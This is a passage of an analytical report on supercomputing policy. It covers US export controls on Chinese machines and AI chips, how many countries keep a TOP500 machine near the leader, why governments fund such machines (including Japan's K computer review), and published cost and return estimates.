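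The university had planned to roughly double Tianhe-2's peak speed in 2015. Instead it replaced the machine's Intel accelerators with its own Matrix-2000 chips and kept the Intel main processors. The upgraded machine appeared on the June 2018 list at 61.4 petaflop/s.

Two further sets of restrictions affected the exascale programme. In June 2019 the department listed Sugon, three chip companies connected with its AMD-based processors, and the Jiangnan institute in Wuxi, which was linked to the Sunway machines. In April 2021 it added three chip designers and the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. Dongarra reports that LineShine is at the Shenzhen centre, which was therefore on the list about two years before development of the machine's hardware began.

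A rule of 7 October 2022 extended the controls beyond named buyers. A company needs a licence to supply controlled goods if it knows that they are for a supercomputer in China. The rule also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. It defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflop/s at 64 bits, or 200 petaflop/s at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). The volume limit distinguishes a compact machine from computers spread across a large site. LineShine meets the definition. Its peak is 27 times the 64-bit threshold, and it stands on 333 square metres, so it would fit within the volume limit even if its cabinets were 3.5 metres tall.

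The same rule restricted AI chips bound for anywhere in China. It covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processed. The Nvidia H200 scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its chips with slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and began considering a chip's performance relative to its area.

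The rules have changed several times since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced worldwide controls on AI chips that again sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration withdrew them that May, before companies had to comply. In January 2026 the department said it would no longer presume that it would refuse applications to sell China chips that score below 21,000 and have memory below a set speed. It would judge those applications case by case. The H200 scores below 21,000, while Vera Rubin scores 64,000 (4,000 × 16), about three times the limit.

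This looks like the 1990s, with a limit that rises as newer products appear. But a sale below the MTOPS limit usually needed no licence then, while under the 2026 rule Chinese buyers still depend on a decision by the Commerce Department, which can change its mind.

### Did the controls delay rivals?

Export controls clearly delayed some machines. The second Cray never reached Bangalore, and Tianhe-2's upgrade came about three years late. But the Tianhe-2 decision did not end China's lead. Tianhe-2 was already first without the upgrade, and its successor, TaihuLight, was faster than even the upgraded Tianhe-2. A country with two separate lines of machines can lose several years on one without falling behind.

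LineShine gives defenders of controls a better example. The Sugon machine that Kahaner described was planned for Shenzhen in 2022 and depended on AMD technology, which Sugon lost after the 2019 listing. LineShine reached the planned speed four years late. But the controls should not be blamed for all four years, because Aurora and JUPITER were two to three years late without such restrictions. If the Sugon machine had slipped by one to three years for ordinary reasons, the controls would account for the other one to three.

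Even this does not measure how long the controls held China back as a country. OceanLight very probably had an exascale peak speed in 2021, so the controls seem to have delayed a second or third Chinese exascale machine more than the first.

The controls were also meant to limit weapons programmes, and TOP500 rankings can't show how well they did that. In 1998 the Department of Energy studied how China, India and Pakistan could use faster computers in their nuclear programmes. It thought China would gain the most, particularly if a ban on nuclear testing came into force. A new nuclear state could design a simple weapon on a personal computer, but more advanced designs need data from real tests as well as fast computers. The controls may have slowed Chinese weapons work considerably or hardly at all.

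### Did they raise costs?

Export controls probably held rivals back, but little of the effect can be measured. India spent about $12 million, roughly the price of one Cray, on C-DAC's first three years and got an institution and a line of machines. That figure excludes the time scientists spent adapting their programs and the forecasts and designs they could have produced on a better machine.

Electricity is the easiest of LineShine's costs to estimate. The machine drew 42 megawatts on HPL, and would have drawn about 36 at El Capitan's efficiency. If it ran at 42 megawatts all year, the extra six would cost about $5 million at an assumed ten cents a kilowatt-hour, which is a small sum for a machine of this size. Designing the processor and discarding faulty chips could cost far more, but the centre has published neither figure.

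American companies also bore some of the cost. They argued that lost sales would leave them less money for research and eventually let foreign competitors overtake them. Figures from McLoughlin and Fergusson make this hard to believe for the early 2000s. American exports of computers and components to China came to $780 million in 2004, about 3% of the industry's exports, and that year's licence applications for China were worth only $35 million, though the controls may have discouraged some companies from applying. The argument is more serious for AI chips because Chinese demand for them is much larger.

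### Did they speed up domestic substitutes?

TaihuLight is the usual example of export controls pushing China to build its own chips, but work on it almost certainly began before the controls. The United States refused China chips in 2015, and a year later TaihuLight, which used a Chinese processor, became the world's fastest computer. Only 22 months passed between the notice to Intel in August 2014 and TaihuLight's first place in June 2016. In that time, engineers would have had to design a new processor, manufacture more than 40,000 of them and assemble the machine. China already had a machine in Jinan in 2011 with processors from the same ShenWei family.

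The refusal therefore did not create TaihuLight's processor. It may still have brought the project more money or persuaded officials to use Chinese chips in more machines. The dates also don't rule out a role for export controls in general. China had dealt with American restrictions since the 1980s, and fear of future ones could have been a reason to start the ShenWei family.

If China was moving away from American chips anyway, as some defenders of export controls argue, it had not got far by November 2015 except in a few state projects. The market-research firm IDC found that 108 of the 109 Chinese machines on that month's TOP500 list used American processor technology.

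The Matrix-2000 accelerator is clearer evidence that the controls had an effect. The university had planned to buy Intel's accelerators and used its own after the refusal. But it described the chip publicly in July 2015, less than a year after the notice to Intel, so here too it had probably begun the design work before the notice, and the refusal made the chip the main plan instead of an alternative.

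For LineShine, the order of events fits the critics' case better. Hardware development started in 2023, after both listings and the October 2022 rule, so all three could have influenced it. The processor uses Armv9, an instruction set that the British company Arm published in 2021, so the design in its present form cannot be older than that. The dates alone don't prove that the controls led to the design, since China had wanted Chinese processors for its exascale machines well before 2019. Kahaner's account of the Sugon machine is more persuasive because it explains how the controls took away the centre's first choice.

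The controls very likely changed what the Shenzhen centre bought. It is less certain that they advanced Chinese chipmaking, because who manufactured the processor is still undisclosed. If a Chinese factory made the chips, China has replaced both the American design and the foreign factory. If a foreign factory made some of them, or the centre used old stock, China still depends on other countries more than its first place suggests.

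Defenders of controls can also point to the number of chips that AI requires. LineShine has 45,360 processors, two in each of its 22,680 nodes. Its theoretical 16-bit peak equals that of about 11,000 H200s, while Colossus already had 200,000 chips in March 2025. A laboratory can reach the top of the TOP500 with a single large batch of processors, even if the factory's defect rate is high. An AI developer needs several times as many, and must replace them every few years to keep up. China's success with LineShine and the delay in Shenzhen are therefore equally weak evidence about whether controls on AI chips will work.

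## How many countries keep a machine near the front?

Three countries have led the TOP500, but in November 2026 eight countries had a machine at least a tenth as fast as the top one. Only three of those eight designed the main processors in their fastest machine, and at most one of the three also manufactured them domestically.

### The count on four lists

The simplest way to count is to divide the HPL score of each country's fastest listed machine by the leader's score. The total number of machines a country has on the list reflects its submission habits more than how close it is to the front. CDRinfo reported 227 Chinese systems on the November 2019 list, and seven years later there were 18. But China's fastest machine had well over half the leader's speed on the 2019 list and ranked first on the later one.

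The table gives each country's best machine as a percentage of the leader. A dash means less than 10%.

| Country | June 2006 | June 2016 | Nov 2025 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 19 | 100 | 82 |
| China | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| Japan | 14 | 11 | 24 | 20 |
| Germany | 13 | – | 55 | 45 |
| France | 15 | – | – | – |
| Italy | – | – | 26 | 26 |
| Switzerland | – | – | 24 | 20 |
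| Finland | – | – | 21 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | – | – | 12 | – |
| Netherlands | – | – | 11 | – |
| South Korea | – | – | – | 16 |
| **Countries** | **4** | **3** | **8** | **8** |

Most of the 2025 column comes from the TOP500 (2025) top ten. The Dutch figure is less certain because it comes from *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026), a survey that Anthropic's Claude wrote, and Balci did not recheck all of its figures.

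Seven countries met the cut-off in June 2026, when LineShine's arrival raised it from 181 to 220 petaflop/s. China entered the count, while Britain and the Netherlands dropped out even though their machines were no slower. Italy's Leonardo ranked 12th on that list with 241.2 petaflop/s, and EuroHPC JU (2026) puts Spain's MareNostrum 5 in 16th place with 175.3. The three machines between them are Britain's Isambard-AI, the American Tuolumne and the Dutch ISEG2, which had held 11th to 13th place the previous November. None of the three scored above 216.5, so no other country reached the cut-off.

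South Korea's HANGANG raised the number of countries with a machine near the front to eight in November. According to Tom's Hardware, the number of machines with at least 100 petaflop/s rose by two between the lists. HANGANG and the American machine Lux appear to account for the increase.

A fast new leader can abruptly reduce the count. In June 2015, Tianhe-2 led with 33.86 petaflop/s, and the ten fastest machines, spread across six countries, all exceeded one-tenth of its score. Saudi Arabia's Shaheen II was seventh and the only newcomer to the top ten, according to The Next Platform. A year later, TaihuLight almost tripled the leading score. Shaheen II was as fast as before, but it fell from 16% of the leader's score to 6%, and Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Germany dropped out of the count.

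The number of countries with a machine near the front rose from three in 2016 to eight in 2026 partly because the leaders have slowed down, so the rise doesn't show that five more governments decided to compete. The top score doubled about every 14 months from 1993 to June 2020, but only about every 30 months since. The rest of the list has gained on it. TOP500 (2020) gave the combined performance of all 500 machines as 2.43 exaflop/s in November 2020. By November 2026 that total had grown eightfold, while the leading score had grown fivefold.

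The countries that qualify also change over time. Machines in India and Sweden ranked fourth and fifth in November 2007, each with more than a fifth of the leader's speed, but neither country qualifies today. Only the United States and Japan qualify on all four lists in the table.

### How many years behind?

A machine's share of the leader's score can be expressed as a delay, which is the time since a TOP500 leader first had at least that machine's score. Switzerland's Alps has 434.9 petaflop/s. Japan's Fugaku took first place in June 2020 with slightly less and had reached 442 petaflop/s by that November, so Alps is six years behind the front. The scores below are from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) and, for HANGANG, Tom's Hardware.

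| Country | Best machine | Petaflop/s | When a leader first scored as much | Years behind, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | El Capitan | 1,809 | Nov 2025 | 1.0 |
| Germany | JUPITER | 1,000 | June 2022 | 4.4 |
| Italy | HPC7 | 571.5 | June 2022 | 4.4 |
| Japan | Fugaku | 442.0 | Nov 2020 | 6.0 |
| Switzerland | Alps | 434.9 | Nov 2020 | 6.0 |
| Finland | LUMI | 379.7 | June 2020 | 6.4 |
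| South Korea | HANGANG | 342.6 | June 2020 | 6.4 |

These delays are coarse because the leading score moves in jumps. No machine led with a score between 442 petaflop/s and 1.1 exaflop/s, so JUPITER and HPC7 get the same delay even though JUPITER is 75% faster. Japan's figure is the time since Fugaku reached its present speed.

A given gap in speed also amounts to more years of delay when the leaders are improving more slowly. A machine with a tenth of the leader's speed was about four years behind at the pace that held until 2020, but is a little over eight years behind at the pace since then. A government can now buy one large machine, run it for most of a decade and still be counted among the countries near the front throughout.

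Nurion, a South Korean national supercomputer, entered the TOP500 list in June 2018 with 13.9 petaflop/s, 11% of the leader's score. Two years later, Fugaku led the list and Nurion's score was only 3% of the leader's. By November 2025 Nurion ranked 126th, according to TOP500's *Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information*.

South Korea's replacement machine, HANGANG, was late. KED Global reported the original plan for a 600-petaflop/s machine by 2024, which the institute expected to lift the country to fifth place. The government planned to spend 262.9 billion won. HANGANG opened in November 2026 at a cost of 382.5 billion won ($276 million), according to The Korea Times' *Korea unveils $276 mil. 'Hangang' supercomputer* (2026), and entered the list in 12th place. The delay lowered South Korea's ranking by several places but barely widened its gap with the leader, since HANGANG's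 score is 16% of the leader's now and would have been only 20% in November 2024.

### Leaving out company machines

The forecast concerns states, so machines that belong to companies should not count. Removing Microsoft's Eagle does not change the count, because the United States has three faster government machines. The Dutch machine in the 2025 column belongs to Nebius, a cloud company, and removing it lowers that year's count from eight to seven.

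Italy's two fastest machines, HPC7 and HPC6, belong to Eni, which is partly state-owned. It is better to count them as company machines, because state-backed compute means computers that a government owns or substantially pays for, and a shareholding in an energy company doesn't meet either condition. Shareholders also don't ordinarily decide who may use a company's computers. Italy still qualifies without these machines because Leonardo, which belongs to the public EuroHPC programme, has 11% of LineShine's score. But Italy would then drop out of the count if a new leader were only 10% faster than LineShine.

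China is harder to classify. LineShine is in a national supercomputing centre, which suggests public ownership, but its designers reportedly built it without public funding. Excluding it for that reason would leave the ten-year-old TaihuLight, with about 5% of El Capitan's speed, as China's best listed machine. The count would then omit a country that very probably has other exascale machines. It makes more sense to count LineShine as a state machine and treat its funding as unknown.

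With these choices, all eight countries remain in November 2026. South Korea remains because of HANGANG. Nurion had fallen below the cut-off long before, and the country's fastest entry in June, at 137.4 petaflop/s, belonged to the company NHN Cloud, according to TOP500.

The eight host countries represent fewer than eight independent buyers, because EuroHPC has a share in JUPITER, LUMI and Leonardo. Balci reports that EuroHPC paid half the cost of JUPITER, with German governments paying the rest, and that a consortium of ten countries helped to fund LUMI. Finland's place in the table therefore depends a good deal on other countries' money. Counting EuroHPC as one buyer leaves six: the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, South Korea and EuroHPC. Germany could reasonably count separately, since its share of JUPITER's cost would have paid for a large machine by itself.

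### Whose processors?

The count falls further, to three, when it includes only countries that designed the main processors in their best machine. China has the LX2 in LineShine, Japan has Fujitsu's A64FX in Fugaku, and the United States has AMD's chips in El Capitan. The other five countries bought American processors. Germany, Switzerland and South Korea chose Nvidia's, while Finland's LUMI and the machines owned by Italy's Eni use AMD's. Leonardo, Italy's best public machine, combines Intel processors with Nvidia accelerators.

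So five of the eight countries are near the front because American companies were willing to sell to them and the US government allowed it. This supports the explanation that supercomputing spread among states because the best processors were for sale. If the sales stopped, the five could fall behind within one generation of machines unless they found another supplier. Besides the United States and China, only Japan has a recent leading machine with a processor of its own, and that processor is more than six years old.

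Even these three countries depend on others. The LX2 and the A64FX use Arm's instruction set, as do the conventional processors in JUPITER, Alps and HANGANG. Five of the eight best machines thus rely on a British company, although Britain is not one of the countries counted.

Manufacturing is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the advanced parts of the AMD chips in El Capitan as well as the A64FX, so neither the United States nor Japan qualifies if the chips in its best machine must also be made domestically. Taiwan has no machine near the front. Whether China qualifies depends on who made the LX2, which its owners have not disclosed. At most one country, therefore, has designed and made the processors in its best machine. The United States comes closer with Aurora, whose conventional processors came from Intel's own factories, but TSMC made important parts of its accelerators.

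China has other processor designs. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) describes a new entry from China Telecom that pairs processors from Hygon with accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese companies. No system with Hygon chips had joined the list since 2018. The new system is too small to affect the count, but it is evidence that Chinese owners outside the national centres can build machines that make the list without buying American chips.

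### Would another cut-off give another answer?

One tenth is a convenient cut-off, not a natural one, so the next table repeats the November 2026 count with others. Its last column includes only countries that qualify with a machine whose main processors were designed domestically.

| Cut-off | Score needed (petaflop/s) | All machines | Without company machines | Own processor design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
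| One half | 1,099 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One quarter | 550 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| One fifth | 440 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| One tenth | 220 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| One twentieth | 110 | At least 12 | At least 11 | 3 |

A forecaster could count anywhere from two to a dozen countries near the front. The number that design their own processors barely changes, so it is the more robust finding.

Britain's near miss shows how arbitrary the one-tenth cutoff can be. The government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, according to The Next Web's *Britain just launched its top supercomputer. Here's how it ranks globally* (2025), and its score is 9.8% of LineShine's. Lockwood reports in *Isambard AI* that the test used 1,260 of the machine's 1,362 nodes. At the same speed per node, another 20 nodes would have put Britain over the cutoff. Spain and the Netherlands came almost as close in June 2006, when each had a machine that scored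 slightly less than a tenth as high as BlueGene/L. Such small differences are a reason to read the count as "about eight" and to give no weight to a change of one or two.

Including unlisted machines can add a country to the count. In November 2025, China's best listed machine was far below the cut-off, and including OceanLight at its reported speed would have raised the count from eight to nine. A year later, including OceanLight or Tianhe-3 makes no difference, because LineShine already puts China in the count and is faster than the reported speed of either machine.

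An unlisted machine could also be faster than the listed leader, which would raise the cut-off. If China had a secret machine of 3 exaflop/s, Italy would no longer qualify unless Eni's computers were counted. At 4 exaflop/s, Finland and South Korea would drop out too, leaving five countries with public machines near the front: China, the United States, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. Nobody has published evidence of such a machine. The largest known unlisted computers belong to AI companies and need a separate count.

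## Why do governments pay for these machines?

Seven of the eight countries near the top of the November 2026 list have a slower machine than China's. Most of them never had a realistic chance of first place, but their governments paid anyway. In budget papers and official statements, they cite prestige, which depends mainly on rank, and four reasons that don't: nuclear weapons, weather forecasts, a domestic computer industry, and access for researchers.

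### Simulating nuclear weapons

The United States began a moratorium on nuclear tests on 2 October 1992. From then on, it had to find other ways to be confident in its weapons, according to a planning document from the Advanced Simulation and Computing Program, which succeeded the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI). NNSA (2022), a history of the programme by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, describes ASCI as a national response to the end of underground testing. The original plan was for $1 billion over five years, according to Netlib's *DOE’s Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative*.

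Nuclear weapons change in storage as metals corrode and explosives age, and engineers who find a change must judge whether the weapon would still work. Before the testing moratorium, the laboratories could test one by exploding it underground. Now they simulate the explosion in three dimensions and check the results against old test data and laboratory experiments.

The ASCI programme aimed to reach 100 teraflop/s by 2004, a target that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory linked to the ageing of the nuclear stockpile. Mark Seager, who led Livermore's work on ASCI machines, said that ASCI White, rated at 10 teraflop/s, was halfway there on a logarithmic scale. It was ten times as fast as ASCI Red, and the target was ten times higher still. BlueGene/L passed 100 teraflop/s on the HPL benchmark in 2005.

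Weapons work has been the most common reason for governments to pay for a top-ranked supercomputer. ASCI's planners believed that ordinary progress in chips would not produce the computer they needed soon enough, so the government had to pay for machines beyond what the market offered. Of the 12 American machines that have ranked first, eight were at the three weapons laboratories, six of them after ASCI began.

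France had the same problem but bought smaller machines. It carried out its last nuclear test in January 1996, and its atomic energy commission, the CEA, then relied on its Simulation programme, which combines supercomputers with a large laser and X-ray equipment. In June 2006 the CEA's Tera-10 had 15% of BlueGene/L's speed. A test ban gives a nuclear power a strong reason to own a large computer, but the French case suggests that the computer need not be the largest.

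### Weather and climate

A weather forecast is useful only if the computer finishes it before the weather arrives. David Michaud, then deputy director for high-performance computing at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), explained why his agency paid for supercomputers in a statement included in *Creating Economic Models Showing the Relationship Between Investments in HPC* (Joseph, Conway and Dekate, 2013). NOAA spent over $1 billion a year on observations and needed supercomputers to turn them into forecasts. He ranked computing just behind computer security among the priorities of the agency's chief information officer. But he also said that NOAA was good at running midsize machines and used other agencies' facilities to learn about the largest ones.

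A faster computer can produce a more detailed weather forecast. The forecasting program divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates the weather at each point in short time steps. Halving the horizontal spacing gives four times as many points and requires steps about half as long, so the arithmetic grows roughly eightfold. Japan's Cabinet Office promised in a briefing paper that the K computer would reduce the spacing in simulations of typhoons and heavy rain from 3.5 kilometres to about 400 metres. That is 8.75 times finer, so covering the same area and period would take about 8.75³, or 670, times as much arithmetic.

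The same rule limits the disadvantage of having a slower machine. A machine with a tenth of the leader's speed can finish a forecast in the same time if its grid is coarser by the cube root of ten, or about 2.2. For example, it could use a spacing of 2.2 kilometres where the leader uses 1. This assumes that both machines use the same number of vertical layers and run the program equally efficiently. The coarser forecast is worse, but it does not become less useful when another country buys a faster computer.

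### A domestic computer industry

Japan called the K project a "key national technology", which it would pursue under a long-term strategy to strengthen the country's competitiveness. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, the project's goals from 2007 included preparing the technology for use in other university and research computers and in other products. Fujitsu sold a commercial version of K, the FX10. The University of Tokyo began operating a 4,800-node FX10 in April 2012, ten months after K first led the TOP500. But the university is a public institution, so the sale is weak evidence that K created a product for the wider market.

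China's 863 Program, a national fund for high technology, helped pay for Tianhe-2. China could not yet have built the machine without imported American chips, but its Chinese builders gained experience by designing the network and the 4,096 front-end processors.

The European Union's 2021 regulation on EuroHPC makes a similar case for industrial policy. It calls for EuroHPC to support a supply chain that reduces the risk of disruption to Europe's access to parts. Buying a fast machine soon can conflict with this aim. JUPITER got Europe past one exaflop/s using Nvidia's processors, and waiting for a European processor of similar speed would have taken longer.

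### Access for researchers and firms

Many public supercomputers are shared services. ARCHER2, at the University of Edinburgh, is a British machine for scientists in engineering, the physical sciences and environmental research. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025), an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, counts more than 2,100 publications that used it. More than 2,650 students and postdoctoral researchers had worked on the machine, and 123 commercial organisations had used it directly or through collaborations.

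ARCHER2, Britain's national supercomputer, has always been less than a tenth as fast as the world's leading machine. A chemist at a British university needs time on a computer large enough for the calculation, and doesn't benefit directly from that computer's rank.

### Did the K computer have to be first?

Japan wanted the K computer to serve all these civilian purposes and also to rank first in the world. Business Recorder's *Japan eyes advanced supercomputer as early as 2010* (2005) reported that the government hoped to regain the top spot it had lost to the United States in 2004. By 2007 the project's formal goals were to reach 10 petaflop/s on Linpack and take first place on the June 2011 list.

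Japan put an unusually clear price on first place in the supercomputer rankings when it revised its plan for the K computer. The plan changed in 2009, when NEC and Hitachi withdrew. According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, cancelling the vector part of the machine saved ¥12.4 billion. Officials proposed to spend ¥9 billion on improvements such as doubling network performance, and another ¥11 billion on extra manufacturing equipment so that K could reach 10 petaflop/s in November 2011 instead of June 2012, in time to take first place.

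That November, a newly elected government held public hearings to look for waste. Renho, a member of parliament, asked science officials what was wrong with being the world's No. 2. The Japan Times (2012) says the question troubled policymakers for years. Another reviewer said that Japan would "not become second-rate just because we don't have this" (International Business Times, *Japan's freeze on supercomputers marks end of era*). The project had already cost ¥54.5 billion and needed about ¥70 billion more.

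The reviewers recommended cutting the next year's budget enough to nearly freeze the project, because taxpayers saw little effect from it. Yukio Edano, who chaired the hearings, said the science ministry had failed to explain what the computer could achieve. A ministry official quoted in Physics Today's *Cuts to science budget moderated in Japan* complained that the reviewers had cut budgets within half an hour and focused on cost and tangible returns.

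Scientists protested, and the deputy prime minister, Naoto Kan, soon promised to reconsider the decision. The Japan Institute of International Affairs attributes the restoration of the money to opposition from scientists and prominent figures in industry. The government still cancelled the ¥11 billion for speeding up the work and postponed the deadline to June 2012, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's summary of changes to the project, *次世代スーパーコンピュータ計画の変更について*. The Cabinet Office's opinion on the 2010 budget request, *「次世代スーパーコンピュータの開発・利用」の平成２２年度概算要求にかかる見解*, gives the planned cost of the whole project as about ¥123 billion. Subtracting ¥11 billion leaves ¥112 billion, the total The Japan Times later gave, so about 91% of the planned money survived.

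Officials also changed their justification for the K computer, promising to put users' needs ahead of those of the computer's developers and to link K to other Japanese supercomputers. In the revised plan, they forecast a rise from 1,000 users to 20,000. These figures are not comparable, because the 1,000 were researchers developing programs for K, while the 20,000 included everyone registered on the country's main supercomputers.

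The Japanese government was less consistent about whether the project should aim for first place. It told the reviewers, in a reply recorded in a Cabinet Office table, that the project would break away from pursuing the world's highest speed, but wrote in its summary of the revised plan that the project would keep aiming for No. 1 performance.

K took first place in June 2011 using only part of the machine, and passed 10 petaflop/s that November. It met the accelerated date without the money meant to speed up the project. The Japan Institute of International Affairs says the project went faster than previously planned, which is true of the June 2012 deadline but not of the date officials had proposed before the review. The cut could have mattered, because if K had first appeared in June 2012 with its final score of 10.51 petaflop/s, it would have come second to America's Sequoia, which scored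 16.32.

The review suggests that the government kept the computer because it would be useful, but was unwilling to spend ¥11 billion more for prestige. This is only one case, though, and the government had already spent 44% of the total when it had to decide. A project still on paper would have been easier to cancel. National pride may also have motivated some of the people who defended K as useful.

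A top-ranked supercomputer can be hard to use. In 2014, when Tianhe-2 ranked first, Chi Xuebin, a senior Chinese supercomputing official, told the South China Morning Post that some of its users would need years, or even a decade, to write the necessary programs.

### Do the machines pay off?

The best-known studies of research output compare American universities. *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2010) examined about 200 institutions, roughly half of which had had a machine on the TOP500 at some point. A university's publications between 1993 and 2007 correlated more strongly with the number of TOP500 lists on which it appeared (0.41) than with a measure that gave more credit for higher ranks (0.26).

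Large universities may have more supercomputers, funding and publications simply because of their size, so Apon and colleagues also compared each university with its own average over time. An increase of one point in their measure of TOP500 presence was associated with about $2.4 million more funding from the National Science Foundation in the same year, and 60 more publications. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at $0.8–4.1 million and 19–100 publications.

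The gains did not last. Presence on the list in the previous year had no detectable effect, and presence two years earlier was associated with $3.1 million less funding and 63 fewer publications. These estimates only weakly support Apon and colleagues' conclusion that universities need to invest consistently. For a university that keeps its higher presence, the three yearly effects add up to about $2.0 million less funding and ten more publications a year.

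Cause and effect are also hard to separate because the foundation pays for some university supercomputers. A university may have a supercomputer because it received a large grant, rather than the other way around. One of the paper's authors worked at IBM, which sold supercomputers.

In a later study, described in HPCwire's *Making the case for HPC just got easier* (2015), researchers compared separate fields at 212 institutions with and without a TOP500 machine. They measured how many publications and doctorates each institution produced relative to its number of staff and the test scores of its incoming graduate students. Chemistry was twice as efficient at institutions with a machine, and civil engineering was 35% more efficient. Physics gained less, and computer science, economics and English did not gain at all.

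It is reassuring that English departments showed no gain, because few literary scholars need a supercomputer. But *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon and Ngo, 2014) also lists history among the fields that benefited, while HPCwire lists evolutionary biology instead of history. If history departments at these universities really did better, the comparison probably reflects some general advantage of the universities as well as the effect of the computer.

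Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang (2026), in *Powering Innovation*, used a stronger design, comparing changes at universities with access to a computing platform with changes at those without. They found a significant improvement in what they call innovation efficiency, which varied by region and type of university. Together, the studies make it likely that large computers help some fields, but they provide little evidence on whether a country gains more from the world's fastest machine than from one a tenth as fast.

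#### Returns in money

Herr estimates ARCHER2's benefits at £4.3 billion, or £8.3 for each £1 of public money, with a 90% range of £4.6 to £24.1. About 87% of the benefits are estimated spillovers, meaning gains to the wider economy from academic research, which Herr acknowledges are very hard to value. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council helped fund the machine and commissioned the evaluation.

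Without the spillovers and the value of publications in themselves, the benefits fall to £517 million. Herr divides this by the service's £99.6 million cost to get £5.2 of benefit for each £1. The benefits would barely cover the total cost if it also included the £412 million of research grants, though that comparison would be too harsh because it would count the grants while ignoring most of the research they paid for. Still, the case for ARCHER2 as an investment depends heavily on how much academic research is worth to the economy, which a study of one computer cannot establish.

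Much larger figures circulate in the industry. Joseph and colleagues, at the market-research firm IDC, reported an average of $356.50 in revenue for each dollar spent on high-performance computing. The US Department of Energy, a major buyer of supercomputers, paid for the study. The average came from 67 examples, mostly in industry, which the report presents as success stories. Revenue also has to cover a product's materials and labour. Profits and savings came to $38.70 per dollar. IDC left out a finance company that had reported $10,057 in revenue per dollar, whose inclusion would have raised the average by half. Joseph and colleagues warned against relying on the data for important decisions.

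Companies with something to sell have paid for or published similar claims. *To Out-compute is to Out-compete* (Nossokoff, Sorensen and Joseph, 2022), which Dell and AMD sponsored, cites revenue of up to $507 per dollar. A paper by Hyperion Research (2023), which the engineering-software company Ansys published, gives $151.90. A finance ministry should give these figures very little weight when deciding whether to buy a national machine.

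### What do leading machines cost?

Some published costs include years of chip design, while others are closer to the price of the finished machine. The dollar figures for Japanese and European machines use rough exchange rates for the year each first led or, for JUPITER, passed one exaflop/s.

| Machine | Reported cost | In US dollars | What the figure covers | Chip development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
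| Earth Simulator (2002) | About ¥60 billion | $480 million | Whole project | Included, at least in part |
| K computer (2011) | About ¥112 billion | $1.4 billion | Whole project, including software | Included |
| Tianhe-2 (2013) | 2.4 billion yuan | $390 million | Machine | Not included for the Intel processors |
| Fugaku (2020) | About ¥130 billion | $1.2 billion | Development programme | Included |
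| Frontier (2022) | About $600 million | $600 million | Machine and some technology development | Mostly not included |
| El Capitan (2024) | About $600 million | $600 million | Machine contract | Mostly not included |
| JUPITER (2025) | About €500 million | $570 million | Purchase and six years of operation | Not included |

K and Fugaku each cost at least twice as much as Frontier. Part of the difference is that Japan designed each processor for a single national project and had few other customers to share the cost, whereas AMD and Nvidia sell related chips to many buyers. The comparison overstates the difference, because K's total includes software, while the United States paid for software and some chip research separately through its Exascale Computing Project.

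Most of these totals also leave out electricity. El Capitan drew 29.7 megawatts on the HPL benchmark. If it ran at that power all year and electricity cost ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity bill would be about $26 million a year. Over five years, that would come to $130 million, more than a fifth of the machine's purchase price.

A slower machine is cheaper, but not in proportion to its speed. South Korea's HANGANG cost $276 million, nearly half the price of El Capitan, but has less than a fifth of El Capitan's speed. This may be partly because the two totals cover different things and partly because components cost more in 2026.

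### When is tenth place worth having?

A government can hold a place behind the leader for decades if it can afford the machine and buy the parts, and if the machine's work keeps its value when another country builds a faster one. Public supercomputing has mostly met these conditions.

Science budgets have usually been able to cover the cost of these machines. ARCHER2 accounts for about a fifth of the £511.5 million of public money in Herr's evaluation, and research grants make up the rest. A research council can treat such a computer as an expensive instrument. Japan's K computer was harder to fit into the budget. The science ministry asked for ¥24.8 billion for 2010, up from ¥19 billion the year before, just as a new government was looking for savings. The largest AI clusters, which cost companies billions of dollars each, would strain a science budget much more.

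Buying parts on the market keeps those costs down because the buyer does not have to pay to develop a competitive processor. A country that misses a generation of machines can also catch up by buying parts, as South Korea did with HANGANG, unless the seller's government refuses an export licence.

Governments may pay for these machines mainly because the work is valuable. A flood forecast or a simulation of an ageing weapon is useful whatever computer a rival owns. A slower machine can produce some of the same results, given more time. LineShine's 22.6-hour drug search would take about nine and a half days on a machine a tenth as fast, which is still practical if the owner will commit the machine for that long.

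Herr's evaluation gives a rough idea of a slower machine's value. It estimates that keeping ARCHER2's predecessor in service would have produced benefits of £1.46 billion, about a third of ARCHER2's. The operators had expected ARCHER2 to do about eleven times as much scientific work as its predecessor. If both estimates are right, a machine with a small fraction of the capacity provides a much larger fraction of the value. Both depend on assumptions, though, and the old hardware might have cost more to maintain than Herr allowed.

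Researchers who want to be first with a particular result are at a disadvantage when a rival can calculate faster. Some simulations also need more memory than a smaller machine has, and running them for longer does not help. A country that needs such a simulation has to simplify it or ask for time on someone else's computer.

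## Who owns the largest AI computers?

American companies own nearly all of the largest AI computers. As recently as 2019, the largest were government machines for science, such as Summit. Pilz and colleagues traced the change up to March 2025 in a paper. Epoch AI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, has since followed the biggest sites with satellite images and building permits.

### Finding the machines

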